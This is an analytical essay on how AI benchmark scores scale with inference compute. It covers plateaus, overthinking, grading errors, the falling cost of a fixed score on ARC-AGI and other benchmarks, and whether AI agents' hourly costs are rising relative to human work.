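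The low point may be a bad place to stop, however. If every attempt uses its whole budget C and succeeds with probability A, the cost per success is C/A. On the line in the worked example, this is lowest when A equals b/ln 10, or 13%:

| Accuracy | Compute per attempt (units) | Compute per success (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 1 | 5 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 |
| 80% | 100 | 125 |

A tester who stopped where the cost per success is lowest would report 13% for a model that can reach 80%. In practice attempts end when they succeed, so the cost per success rises more slowly, but its low point only moves to about 14%. Stopping there could be reasonable for someone who wants as many successes as possible for their money and doesn't mind which tasks the model solves, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model can do a particular dangerous thing.

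The largest budgets went to a cyber range, a simulated company network in which the model has to complete 32 steps. AISI estimates that the exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. At 100 million tokens, three of the five models were still improving. The two that had levelled off were the oldest, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, its Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. This is a single exercise with five attempts per model, and AISI's test would count a curve as rising if the model completed one extra step in one attempt.

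### Saturation in open models

Prucs and colleagues found plateaus in their tests of open models, which answered each question once and could write as much as their context windows allowed. On GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH500 (competition problems), the best scores stopped improving before compute reached about 10^16 operations per question. On the 2025 AIME and the science questions of GPQA, the best scores kept improving up to much higher compute. Prucs and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning cannot make up for a model's inability to solve a problem.

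Most of their points are different models, though, so a flat stretch on their chart doesn't show that any one model had stopped improving. Better evidence comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which they ran at three levels of reasoning effort:

| Benchmark | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.2% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| MATH500 | 89.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| GPQA | 55.0% | 68.6% | 70.7% |
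| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 56.6% | 80.0% |

The same model's scores are flat on school arithmetic from the start, flat on MATH500 after medium effort, nearly flat on GPQA and still climbing steeply on the AIME. The AIME figures come from only 30 questions, and the official scores for the same settings are 37.1% at low effort, 72.1% at medium and 91.7% at high. The official scores rise more from low to medium effort than from medium to high, so AIME scores clearly improve with effort, but the shape of the curve is uncertain.

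*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) averaged the ten best models at each level of token use and found that, in every half-year of releases, scores levelled off as token use rose. The token count at which scores peaked generally grew over time. This comparison has the same weakness, since the models that write the most may not be the best ones.

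Prucs and colleagues also found that nearly all of the models used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones. This pattern would appear even if the extra reasoning always helped, because hard questions make models both write more and fail more often.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Testing whether long reasoning itself does harm requires varying its length on the same questions. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this in two ways in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, using nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and the Qwen team. In the controlled version, they told the model how much to reason, using a token budget or an effort setting. In the natural version, they didn't specify a length, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest reasoning.

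They designed their tasks to mislead models. In one, the prompt mentions two things, such as an apple and an orange, then includes up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. In both versions of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all of these questions correctly with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% with long reasoning. When the irrelevant material was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled version, while OpenAI's o3 improved with longer reasoning.

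DeepSeek's R1 had the largest fall, from 70% to 30% with five irrelevant statements. This happened only in the natural version, not when Gema and colleagues set the budget themselves. R1 may have kept reasoning because it was already confused, in which case the long reasoning did not cause the fall. The controlled results are better evidence of harm, but they are smaller and more mixed.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study correlated most strongly with grades, at 0.73. Without examples, several models gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress as they reasoned for longer, and their predictions got worse. Giving them 8 or 16 examples of other students mostly removed the effect.

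In the natural version of logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, almost every model became less accurate as its reasoning grew longer. Results in the controlled version were mixed. Claude Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered as its reasoning grew longer. In the longest answers, models often tried every possible arrangement and doubted sound deductions.

Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so their results show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but not that it often does. Other researchers have found declines on less artificial questions. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites five studies in which accuracy rises with reasoning length and then falls. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks when a model changes its answer and links extended reasoning to abandoning correct answers.

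*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose from harmful overthinking, which is useful for reading a log-x chart. Overthinking is merely verbose when the model already has the right answer and keeps writing, which costs money and flattens the curve. Harmful overthinking replaces a right answer with a wrong one and makes the curve fall. A benchmark average can hide this harm completely, since a model that gets five more questions right but five others newly wrong will appear to have reached a plateau.

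### Why a curve stops rising

Sometimes a curve is flat because the model has little left to gain. A model that scores 93% on school arithmetic at every effort level can gain at most seven points, and errors in the benchmark may put some of those out of reach. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly would score 97%.

Faulty grading also flattens curves. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge the answers, and later checked a sample with two stronger models. The small judge had rejected 22 of 184 correct answers, or 12%. Nearly all of the disagreements came from three of the 20 questions in the sample. If a judge always rejects the right answer to a question, the model can't earn that point however much compute it uses, and the curve will level off at a score that understates the model's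 ability.

A curve can also flatten when a model reaches the limit of its ability, because it lacks a fact it needs or cannot carry out a step however often it tries. It should then fail the same questions at every budget, and fresh attempts should not help. Fresh attempts did help on Humanity's Last Exam, where one attempt with the full budget solved 42% of the questions on average and ten attempts sharing that budget solved 61% at least once. For most models, the single-attempt curve had flattened before the model reached that limit.

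On HealthBench, the same change raised the share of successes from 50% to 78%, where a success is a score above 0.38. That gain is harder to trust because part of it may come from the small judge's errors. The judge scored 17% of a sample of answers too high by more than 0.2, and about as many too low by that much. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out, as they would in an average, but counting the best of ten attempts favours answers that the judge scored too high.

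Without feedback, a model can stop improving well below its ceiling, because it cannot identify which answers to keep. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when they were not. AISI expects extra compute to help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and least where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy.

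Even a checker that makes few mistakes may limit the gains from more attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. After 1,000 attempts, it will have accepted about ten right answers and ten wrong ones. The model has almost certainly found a right answer, but a user who picks one of the accepted answers at random has only an even chance of getting a right one. More attempts would not improve those odds. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, point out that the curve can even turn down if the system picks the answer with the highest score from an imperfect judge. With more answers, it is more likely that a wrong one gets an undeservedly high score.

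The remaining cause is a limit set by the tester. An agent allowed only 50 turns cannot use a budget that would last for 500, and one that fills its context window has to stop unless something shortens the text. On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy reportedly peaks when a model may use 16,000 reasoning tokens in a single reply. McFadyen and colleagues kept that limit on each reply but allowed many replies, and accuracy rose 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million total tokens. The earlier peak was the limit of what the models could do in a single reply.

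Several of these causes can act together, and the shape of the curve doesn't show which ones are responsible. McFadyen and colleagues do not know how much of the plateau on HealthBench comes from missing medical knowledge, the judge or their own set-up. To find out, a tester would have to regrade the failures, run separate attempts, add feedback and lift the limits, one change at a time.

### Reporting scores as curves

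Most published scores come with too little information to tell whether a model had reached a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report results on their benchmarks, including papers, leaderboards and company announcements. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 77% gave no time limit and 93% gave no cost limit. Nearly half did not disclose how many answers the model could submit.

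METR considers a single score sufficient if the curve flattens at a fairly low budget. For its own measurements of time horizons, it gave models enough tokens for their success rate to plateau. If a curve never flattens, the score depends on the budget at which the tester stopped.

The token budget can change a result a great deal. AISI estimated the length of cyber tasks, measured in skilled human working time, that one recent model could complete with 80% reliability. The estimate was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. AISI therefore recommends reporting the whole curve and treating its last point as a lower bound if the curve is still rising. McFadyen and colleagues add that tests of successive models should cover the same wide range of budgets, because newer models often gain more at the upper end.

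Measuring a curve need not take much more compute than measuring a single score. With the method McFadyen and colleagues used, attempts at the largest budget also give the results for every smaller budget. METR warns that this is only an approximation, since a model that knows it has a small budget may work differently from one that expects a large budget. The method also produces only curves that cannot fall. For tasks without a reliable checker, the tester should also plot the accuracy of the final answer. The gap between the two curves would show how often models find a right answer but don't give it as their final answer.

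Fixed budgets are still useful for showing users what performance they can get for a given amount of spending. METR also notes that a low limit can separate models that would all score close to 100% with a high one. Evaluators can report the limit in both cases.

The largest budgets will remain expensive to test, particularly on tasks that need several attempts. AISI is trying to predict results at high budgets from runs at lower ones, and to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which a model stops solving new tasks. Prediction will be difficult if all the available points lie in the middle of the curve, where an S-curve looks like a straight line.

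## How to tell a cheaper model from a more capable one

A new model has its own curve on a log-x chart, and that curve can differ from an older model's in three ways. A shift to the left makes every score cheaper by the same factor. A steeper slope adds more points for each tenfold increase in compute. A higher ceiling lets the model reach scores that the older one would not reach at any budget. One formula covers all three:

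A = a + b · log10(f · C), up to a ceiling of M

A is accuracy, C is compute, b is the slope and f is the factor by which the new model reduces the compute needed. Suppose the model in the worked example levels off at 80% accuracy. The table compares it with three invented successors that each change only one of these numbers.

| Model | 1 unit | 10 units | 100 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
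| Old model | 20% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Ten times cheaper | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Twice the slope | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Ceiling of 95% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |

If accuracy rises 30 points with each tenfold increase in compute, making the model ten times cheaper raises accuracy by 30 points at the same budget, until the curve reaches its ceiling of 80%. A buyer who already spends 100 units to reach that ceiling gains no accuracy from the cheaper model, but can now get the same 80% for 10 units.

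A test at one budget can't distinguish these models. At 10 units, the cheaper model and the one with the steeper curve both score 80%, and at 100 units all four models score 80%. The higher ceiling shows only at budgets where the old model has stopped improving, and testers are least likely to run an old model at those budgets.

On the straight part of the line, making a model cheaper has the same effect as making it better. If a tenfold increase in budget adds 30 points, a model that scores 30 points higher at every budget has the same line as one that reaches each score at a tenth of the cost.

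### Why Ord ranks a shift below the other two

Ord's essay on log-x charts treats a left shift of the curve as less impressive than a steeper slope or a higher ceiling. Ord argues that when costs rise exponentially, people don't usually regard cutting them by a constant factor as great progress. A steeper slope would be a substantial improvement, as would a ceiling that rises from 40% to 80%.

Ord's example of a steeper slope is alpha-beta pruning, a method from early game-playing programs. A simple minimax program looks ahead by trying every move, every reply to it, and so on. With 10 possible moves at each turn, looking eight turns ahead means examining 10^8, or 100 million, positions. Alpha-beta pruning drops a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already examined, because no other reply can make it better. If the program examines the best moves first, it needs only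 about 2 × 10^4, or 20,000, positions.

With pruning, the compute needed still rises exponentially with the number of turns, but the exponent is half as large, so the same computer can search about twice as far ahead. A computer ten times faster, running the simple program without pruning, would search one turn further. On a chart of turns against the logarithm of compute, pruning doubles the slope, while the faster computer shifts the line without changing its slope.

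Ord also points to a chart that METR published in 2024, which plots scores on AI research tasks against the time allowed. The curves for several language models lie close together, while the curve for human experts is steeper and eventually rises above them. Making the models cheaper would not remove this difference in slope. If the human curve is twice as steep, making the models ten times faster only means that people need ten times as long to overtake them.

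Ord's ranking suits chess better than it suits benchmarks. A chess program can always look further ahead, so a constant factor soon stops mattering. In the worked example, however, a 100-fold cut in cost, or two tenfold cuts, is enough to raise the score from 20% to 80%. Such cuts also accumulate from year to year, as they did in computer hardware. But they cannot raise a model's score above its ceiling, and on that point Ord's ranking seems right.

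Slopes change in practice, at least for training compute. Epoch AI cites a comparison in which a newer reinforcement learning recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the group-scoring method that DeepSeek used for R1. The experiments were much smaller than the training runs for o1 or o3.

### The ARC-AGI-1 leaderboard in June 2025

By June 2025, ARC Prize had tested enough of OpenAI's models at overlapping costs for Ord to compare them, which the o3 chart had not allowed. In an addition to the essay, Ord reported substantial progress between generations, with newer models scoring higher than older ones at the same cost or matching their scores at a lower cost. All of the models still seemed to follow a similar S-curve, shifted left towards lower costs. Ord therefore attributed most of the improvement to lower cost, which had fallen about 50-fold for the same score since o1-preview.

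This fall in cost came only nine months after OpenAI released o1-preview. At that rate, costs would fall about 180-fold in a year, compared with the fourfold fall Ord had assumed in January. OpenAI's 80% cut in the price of o3 that same month may account for a factor of five, which would leave a factor of about ten for better models and everything else.

Ord thought the models had probably also become more capable, but that the chart didn't clearly show it, because each model's results covered too short a range of costs to reveal a change in slope or ceiling. This caveat is important because ARC Prize says the lines on its leaderboard typically level off with more reasoning time. A few points from the middle of two S-curves will look like a shift whether or not the curves end at the same height.

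### New tasks, reliability and tokens

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI looked at individual tasks instead of the average curve. They split the difference between older and newer models into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solved in at least two separate attempts, a rule meant to exclude lucky successes. Reliability is how often the model succeeded on the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many output tokens it needed to solve them. For each benchmark, they estimated how all three changed with model generation, allowing for task difficulty. The table shows where they found a statistically significant improvement.

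| Benchmark | Solves more tasks | Solves them more reliably | Uses fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TerminalBench | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FrontierMath | Yes | Yes | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Yes | Yes | No |
| HealthBench | Yes | No | Yes |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models improved mainly by solving new tasks (reach) and solving tasks more consistently (reliability), and less by using fewer tokens. On the cyber tasks, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, the gains in reach and reliability were largest on hard tasks, or appeared to be.

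That conclusion depends on how many benchmarks show each kind of gain. The sizes of the gains are hard to compare, since reach is measured as a share of tasks and efficiency as a number of tokens. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, so the analysis could have missed real savings. McFadyen and colleagues repeated it on tasks that every model had solved and found much the same pattern.

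These results conflict with Ord's reading less than they seem to. Suppose an old model needs 12 million tokens for a task and a new one needs 8 million. With a budget of 10 million, the task counts as newly solved, although the new model uses only a third fewer tokens. Higher reliability can also amount to a saving in tokens. If right answers can be recognised by a checker, raising a model's success rate from a quarter to a half cuts the average number of attempts it needs from four to two.

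The shapes of the curves are better evidence against a simple shift. McFadyen and colleagues report that newer models begin to succeed at smaller token budgets, reach higher scores and, on every benchmark except HealthBench, improve faster. The curve therefore both shifts and steepens, and where the older model had already levelled off, the newer one probably has a higher ceiling too.

Newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, according to AISI's summary of this work. Some of that could be chance, since each model makes only a few attempts at each task. But if a newer model were merely a cheaper version of its predecessor, we wouldn't expect it to do worse on any task.

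### Why the pace depends on the budget

AISI earlier estimated that the leading models' time horizons on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, measured at 80% reliability with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI now finds that the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget, they would double about every 2.9 months with the larger one. At those rates, they would grow about sixfold in a year with the smaller budget and about 17-fold with the larger.

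The leading models' estimated horizon is also much longer at the larger budget, about 14 hours compared with two. AISI attributes this to a fixed budget running out on the longest tasks first. A newer model's advantage is mostly on those tasks, so a test with a small budget misses much of it.

AISI found that newer models' lead in time horizon grew with the budget, which points to a steeper slope or a higher ceiling. A left shift alone, where the new model just needs less compute for the same result, would not normally produce this. If each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by the same percentage for old and new models, a left shift would give the new model the same proportional lead at every budget, and progress would look equally fast at all of them. If the curves were flattening, that lead would shrink as budgets grew. However, the evidence covers only cyber tasks, and the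 horizons come from a fitted curve.

### The falling cost of a given score

Many users care less about the shape of a curve than about the cost of reaching a certain score, which researchers call the cost at fixed capability. On a log-x chart with a dollar axis, the horizontal distance between an old curve and a new one at the same score shows how far this cost has fallen. Any of the three changes can lower it, so a falling cost does not by itself show that models have only become cheaper.

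Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, studied models priced between April 2024 and November 2025. The team, based at MIT, multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest prices on offer at the time, and fitted this equation:

log(price) = β0 + β1 · logit(score) + β2 · t

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and t is time. Because the equation controls for the score, β2 gives the yearly change in price for models that score equally well. The main estimates leave out any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one.

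Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year on science questions, mathematics and software tasks. The software estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 19 models, compared with 93 for the science questions. With all models included, the annual factor was almost half as large. After allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition, they attribute about a threefold fall in price each year to better algorithms.

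Earlier estimates of the decline in token prices ranged from tenfold to 1,000-fold a year. One reason for the difference is that reasoning models generate more tokens, so the price of an answer can fall less than the price of a token.

Gundlach and colleagues also measured how fast scores rise when the cost of running the benchmark stays the same. On the science questions of GPQA, scores rose about half as fast as they did without that restriction. Roughly half of the apparent progress there was therefore associated with higher spending, which moves a model along its curve of score against cost without improving the curve. Much less of the progress in mathematics and software was associated with spending. These are correlations, but they help distinguish better models from higher spending more directly than a list of record scores does.

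In a February 2026 article, Epoch AI reported that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. The article estimated the general rate of decline at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, from September 2026, raised the estimate to about 13-fold.

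Part of this fall may come from using benchmarks to define capability. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one's reasoning, a method called distillation. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so two models with the same score may not be equally useful.

### Why single examples can fall much faster

The best-known price drops are much faster than these averages. According to Epoch AI's September article, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. The price fell 750-fold, or more than 80-fold a year.

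One reason is that such examples usually start when a model first reaches an impressive score, often by using a lot of compute on the flat upper part of its curve. The version of o3 that OpenAI showed in December 2024 needed about 170 times the compute to gain its last 12 points on ARC-AGI-1. A later model that solves those puzzles without a thousand attempts at each doesn't need that extra compute. The price of reaching the score then falls about 170-fold, even if the price per token stays the same.

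The averages also include lower scores, which were already cheap. In the highest group of GPQA scores, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. ARC-AGI-1 shows a similar difference over roughly a year, although the later models come from three different companies:

| Score to match | Cost per puzzle around the end of 2024 | Model that matched or beat it in late 2025 | Its cost per puzzle | Fall |
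|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $1.31 (o1, high) | Grok 4 Fast, 48.5% | $0.031 | At least 42-fold |
| About 75% | $27 (o3, low) | Gemini 3 Pro, 75% | $0.49 | About 55-fold |
| 87.5% | $4,560 (o3, high) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 90.5% | $11.64 | About 390-fold |

The late-2025 figures in the first two rows come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum comment, and those in the last row come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these benchmarks. Even the smallest fall is several times Epoch AI's estimated average, so the starting point cannot fully explain the falls.

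The last row also shows that a gain in capability can look like a fall in price. GPT-5.2 Pro cost a little less than half as much as o3's low setting and scored about 15 points higher. Compared at the score of o3's high setting, GPT-5.2 Pro is 390 times cheaper. The ratio is so large because, where a curve is nearly flat, a small difference in score corresponds to a huge difference in cost.

### Ord's forecast for o3's score

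Ord's January 2025 estimate of about five years started from a 1,000-fold gap between the cost of o3's high setting and that of a person. Closing such a gap takes log(1,000)/log(r) years if costs fall by a factor of r each year:

| Annual fall in cost | Years for a 1,000-fold fall |
|---|---|
| 4-fold (Ord's assumption) | 5.0 |
| 5-fold | 4.3 |
| 10-fold | 3.0 |
| 13-fold | 2.7 |

Ord's own best guess was somewhat less than five years, partly because the estimates were so uncertain, but still a matter of years.

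In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the earlier score of 87.5%, at a presumed $44 per puzzle, according to a forum comment. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5%, the first result above 90%. It cost $11.64 per puzzle, still two to four times the $3 to $5 that a person would cost.

Anthropic's Opus 4.8 closed that remaining gap. In ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, its low setting scores 88.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.67 per puzzle. ARC Prize tested the model in spring 2026, so the score reached human-level cost within about a year and a half of the o3 announcement, and another model may have done so sooner. The cost per puzzle fell about 6,800-fold, from $4,560 to $0.67. Ord was too pessimistic about this benchmark, and a projection based on the 13-fold rate would have been too.

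ARC Prize's explanation weakens the result as evidence about AI in general. ARC Prize (2025) believes that developers' models have overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, it found that the model used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 stands for green, although the prompt contained neither the code nor the benchmark's name. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of similar data.

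ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a model could overfit even when the test puzzles are secret. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The model then has much less to work out during the test. The developer has in effect moved some of the cost from inference to training, where it doesn't appear on the leaderboard.

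ARC Prize doesn't know how much this practice helped. OpenAI had also trained the original o3 on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so the model at the start of the comparison had practised too. Still, Ord's forecast used general rates of progress, and a puzzle format that developers could train for is a poor test of those rates. A fairer test would track the cost of completing tasks that nobody had a reason to train for.

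### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the coloured grids but requires more steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with about 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1. Scores and costs have moved quickly here too:

| Tested | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's program | 54% | $31 |
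| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Spring 2026 | Opus 4.8, low | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Spring 2026 | Opus 4.8, medium | 71.7% | $2.39 |

Poetiq wrote a program that has a model repeatedly check and revise its answers, which added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score for 38 times the cost without changing the model. GPT-5.2 Pro then matched that score for half the money. The two Opus models allow a closer comparison because they come from one company and cost about the same per puzzle. The newer one scored 34 points higher for about 20 cents more. Its curve has clearly improved, but one earlier result is not enough to tell whether the curve moved left, became steeper or gained a higher ceiling.

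ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules and goal the player has to discover. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people. The best models scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for Opus 5 in July.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two set-ups. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. These are the scores and the total costs of the runs:

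| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

At maximum effort, preserving the reasoning added 36 points and cut the cost by a third without any change to the model. On a chart with a logarithmic x-axis, this would look like a better model. A comparison between generations therefore has to keep both the surrounding software and the budget fixed.

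The standard set-up also reverses the usual relation between cost and accuracy. From medium effort upwards, the score rose while the cost fell by almost half. The model probably made fewer moves because it reasoned more before each one, although ARC Prize does not break down the cost that way. A setting that allows more reasoning can therefore appear further left on the cost axis than one that allows less.

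By November 2026, the ARC-AGI benchmarks had little room left for higher scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which suggests that the remaining 1.5% reflects the benchmark more than the models. When several models reach the same ceiling, the chart can only show which of them is cheaper, but *Results* gives no costs.

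## Whether rising bills make AI dearer than human work

The cost of reaching a given score has fallen several-fold a year, yet many AI bills have grown. In an online discussion of Ord's work, one participant reported that a monthly bill had risen from a few hundred dollars to a few thousand within about a year. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes a much faster increase among the company's researchers, with their use valued at the prices customers pay. Doubling every month would increase use about 4,000-fold in a year, so that pace can't last long.

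A bill has three parts:

bill = number of tasks × human cost per task × cost ratio

The cost ratio is the cost of completing a task with a model divided by the cost of having a human do the same task. If people give models more tasks, or longer ones, the bill rises even if the ratio stays the same. AI becomes more expensive relative to human work only if the ratio rises, and it costs more than a human only if the ratio exceeds 1.

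### Larger tasks or a larger share of human cost

Ryan Greenblatt, who got 43% on ARC-AGI-1 with GPT-4o, distinguishes between spending more because a task is larger and spending a larger share of what a human would cost. Suppose an engineer costs $120 an hour and a model completes one-hour tasks for $3.60, a cost ratio of 3%. Each of the next two models can complete tasks eight times as long as the one before. The table shows two ways the bill could grow:

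| | 1-hour task | 8-hour task | 64-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | $120 | $960 | $7,680 |
| Model, same share of human cost | $3.60 (3%) | $28.80 (3%) | $230 (3%) |
| Model, ten times the share at each step | $3.60 (3%) | $288 (30%) | $23,040 (300%) |

In the second row, the cost per task grows 64-fold, but the ratio of the model's cost to a human's stays the same. In the third, the models make the same progress in task length, but after two steps a human costs a third as much as the model. Greenblatt would call only the third row inference scaling, because gains of that kind run out once spending approaches human cost.

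Greenblatt expects a model's costs to grow in proportion to task length at first, as a human's do, and then much faster as the model nears its limits. With better models, costs would stay proportional for longer tasks. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from extending this proportional range, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but used invented data to illustrate the argument. AISI found that tokens grow roughly as human time to the power 0.7 to 1.0, which fits Greenblatt's account, at least for tasks that some model can solve.

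### Ord's hourly costs

Ord raised the question in December 2025 in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, which defines an agent's "hourly" cost as the cost of completing a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. The hours are human working hours, so if a task takes a human two hours and the model's run costs $20, the hourly cost is $10, however quickly the model finishes.

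METR could not simply supply these costs, because it sometimes gives models many times more compute than they need to reach a plateau. Ord instead used a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. Both axes are logarithmic, with cost per task on the horizontal axis and time horizon on the vertical. If H(C) is the horizon a model reaches with C dollars per task, then

hourly cost = C / H(C)

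On this chart, lines of constant hourly cost have a slope of 1, with cheaper rates further left. Ord calls the point where a model's curve touches the cheapest such line the model's sweet spot. At that point, spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by 1%. Diminishing marginal returns begin somewhat before the sweet spot, although Ord describes them as beginning there. The average return per dollar is highest at the sweet spot, and by then the return on an extra dollar has already fallen from its peak to that average.

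The saturation point comes later, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord acknowledges that this ratio of one tenth is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the curves look flat.

The chart puts a human software engineer at $120 an hour, and Ord reads these rates for the models:

| Model | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | |
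| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 at the start of its final plateau |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 at its full 1.5-hour horizon |

GPT-5's rates work out to about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, so a task less than three times as long costs about 25 times as much. On tasks at its full horizon, o3 costs almost three times as much as the engineer and fails half the time.

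Ord found a weak but clear tendency for models with longer horizons to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, METR's trend partly reflects unsustainable spending, and practical use will keep falling further behind it.

Ord was cautious about this evidence because the chart covers only a few models. He did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend line. In a later discussion, he said the data were enough to raise the question but not to answer it.

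METR based its cost estimates for o3 and GPT-5 on the costs of o1, an expensive model, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. If they were five times lower, o3's highest rate would fall from $350 to $70 and GPT-5's from $120 to $24, both well below the human rate. Much of the upward trend depends on these two models, which combine long horizons with high costs, so correcting their prices could weaken it a lot.

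Epoch AI objects that Ord's analysis covers only models that were state of the art when they came out, so it omits how much cheaper the same capability later becomes. If prices fell fivefold a year, a cost of $350 an hour would drop below $120 in about eight months. Ord accepts that such costs come down but worries about the delay. If each new horizon arrives at a higher multiple of human cost, users will have to wait longer each time before AI work at that horizon is worth buying.

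### Curves from runs that METR cut short

METR drew its curves by giving each model one large budget and, at each smaller cost, counting unfinished runs as failures. A model told it has $100 may spend the first $20 exploring and submit nothing by that point, although it might have finished if it had been told its limit was $20.

Some curves in METR's chart turn up sharply at the end because the models didn't submit their answers until the last moment. They had probably been making progress while their curves looked flat. Greenblatt pointed out, and Ord agreed, that the curves therefore don't show the best performance available at each cost, and that this probably affects GPT-5's results at low budgets. METR recommends telling both humans and agents their budgets in advance, but does not know how much difference this makes in practice.

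Ord partly supported the distinction between larger tasks and larger shares. On METR's chart, the early parts of the curves rise even faster than Greenblatt assumed. Some have a slope of 5 or more, so doubling the spending lengthens the horizon at least 32-fold. This makes the early stretch look even more different from the expensive one that follows. But Ord also noticed that OpenAI's newer models were not always better value. When METR plotted horizons against tokens, o1 achieved longer horizons than o3 or GPT-5 at small budgets.

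Even when a new model's curve is better everywhere, its saturation point can be more expensive per hour than the old model's, as Ord added, because the new model may be able to continue, at a high price, into tasks that the old one could not do at all. Ord said the same of sweet spots, but there it is impossible. The new model has a longer horizon at every cost, including that of the old sweet spot, so its hourly rate there is lower than the old model's best. Its own best rate can't be higher than that.

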